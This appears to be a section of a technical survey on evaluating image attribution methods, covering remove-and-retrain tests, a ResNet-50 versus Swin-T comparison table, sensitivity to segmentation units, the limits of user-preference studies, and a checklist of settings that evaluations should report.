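In the 2019 remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. One reason, described earlier, is that the mask can reveal the class. Another is that the evidence in an image is redundant, so a new network can learn from evidence that the original ignored.

Cai and colleagues add a third reason, which concerns the signs of the scores. Removing the pixels with the highest scores first leaves the most negative pixels in place, and these may also show the object. Suppose the logits of two classes are 1 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 0.73. A feature that adds 0.5 to the first logit and 2 to the second lowers that probability to 0.38. The feature's score is positive when explaining the logit but negative when explaining the probability, and a retrained network could still use the feature to recognise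 the first class.

They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead and fine-tuning only the network's final layer. This takes about a hundredth of the computation and leaves the rest of the original network unchanged. A second run removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves on ImageNet; a larger area is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
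|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated gradients with noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Most of these results differ sharply between the two networks, as in the August benchmark. Cai and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients fail on Swin-T partly because opposing effects cancel along the straight path from the baseline. Their example is $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), where both inputs score zero. They propose averaging over other paths, but the Shapley values, which average over both orders of restoring the two inputs, are also zero.

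The test has two weaknesses. Cai and colleagues validate it partly by noting that integrated gradients score best on small datasets, as theory led them to expect, but a test should check whether such expectations hold. Keeping pixels also doesn't stop the mask from leaking information. The kept and removed areas share an outline, and a map that traces the object could now score higher because of it.

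### Do the units change the answer?

Even a faithful score may depend on where someone drew the boundaries. Three repeat runs can check this:

- Shift a patch grid by half a cell in each direction.
- Reseed the segmentation. SLIC starts from a regular grid of centres, so moving that grid has the same effect as a new seed.
- Halve and double the number of regions.

The regions differ between runs, so their scores can't be matched one to one. They can be compared by spreading each region's score over its pixels, adding up the pixel scores in small cells common to both runs, and computing a rank correlation over the cells. Repeating a run with the same units but new random masks shows how much disagreement comes from sampling. If the repeat run gives a correlation of 0.95 and shifting the grid gives 0.60, most of the disagreement after the shift comes from the units.

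In the earlier traffic-light example, four patches of the misaligned grid each have a Shapley value of 0.25, while one patch of the shifted grid has a value of 1. Splitting each patch's value evenly among its 8-pixel cells gives 0.0625 for each of 16 cells in the first map and 0.25 for each of four cells in the second. Averaging the maps gives 0.156 for each of the object's four cells and 0.031 for each of the other 12, so the average locates the object better than the misaligned grid alone.

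An explanation can be stable without being faithful, since a map with the same score everywhere never changes. In the August benchmark, attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat. A few pictures can also dominate the average instability score. In a repeat test of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16, the score averaged 18.1 over 100 pictures, but the median was 2.0 and the worst case was 523. Different software and settings changed ordinary Grad-CAM's average on that network from 1.94 to 0.27.

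### What user preference shows

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) asked people to rate maps from ordinary occlusion and from its modified version. People rated the modified maps higher for goodness, satisfaction, trust and understanding, by about two standard deviations for trust. These ratings, like the preferences for ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP, show that people find a map clear or convincing, but they can't show that the network uses the marked region, because the participants don't know how the network works. A convincing map can do harm if it makes people trust a classifier that relies on a watermark.

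*Less is More* (2025) argues for evaluating attribution methods with objective faithfulness metrics rather than human judgment. That is reasonable for faithfulness, but an explanation also has to be useful to somebody. Researchers can test usefulness by giving people a task with a right answer, as in the earlier study of black borders, where the most confident group did little better than guessing.

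### What to report

Small omissions can make a result impossible to interpret. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a high deletion score is good there. It also stops at 90% of the picture and measures area in percentage points, so its maximum is 90 instead of 1. A report of an explanation or a comparison should state:

- Unit: pixel, patch, superpixel or channel, the number of units, and any enlargement of the map.
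- Segmentation settings: the algorithm, its version, compactness or similar parameters, and the seed.
- Baseline: the fill used for scoring and the fill used for testing. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tests with the dataset's mean colour so that the fill doesn't match the black baseline of integrated gradients. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, mean and blur, and separate figures would also show how much they differ.
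- Output explained: the class, and whether the score is a logit or a probability.
- Pooling: how colours and pixels combine, and how the test breaks ties. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* adds signed colour scores and breaks ties row by row, while *FRInGe* (2026) takes the largest absolute colour score, so the same attribution can produce two different rankings.
- Budget: the number of classifier runs for each explanation, along with the order, size and number of removal steps in the test.
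- Controls: random scores on the same units, repeat runs with new seeds, and results with shifted or resized units.
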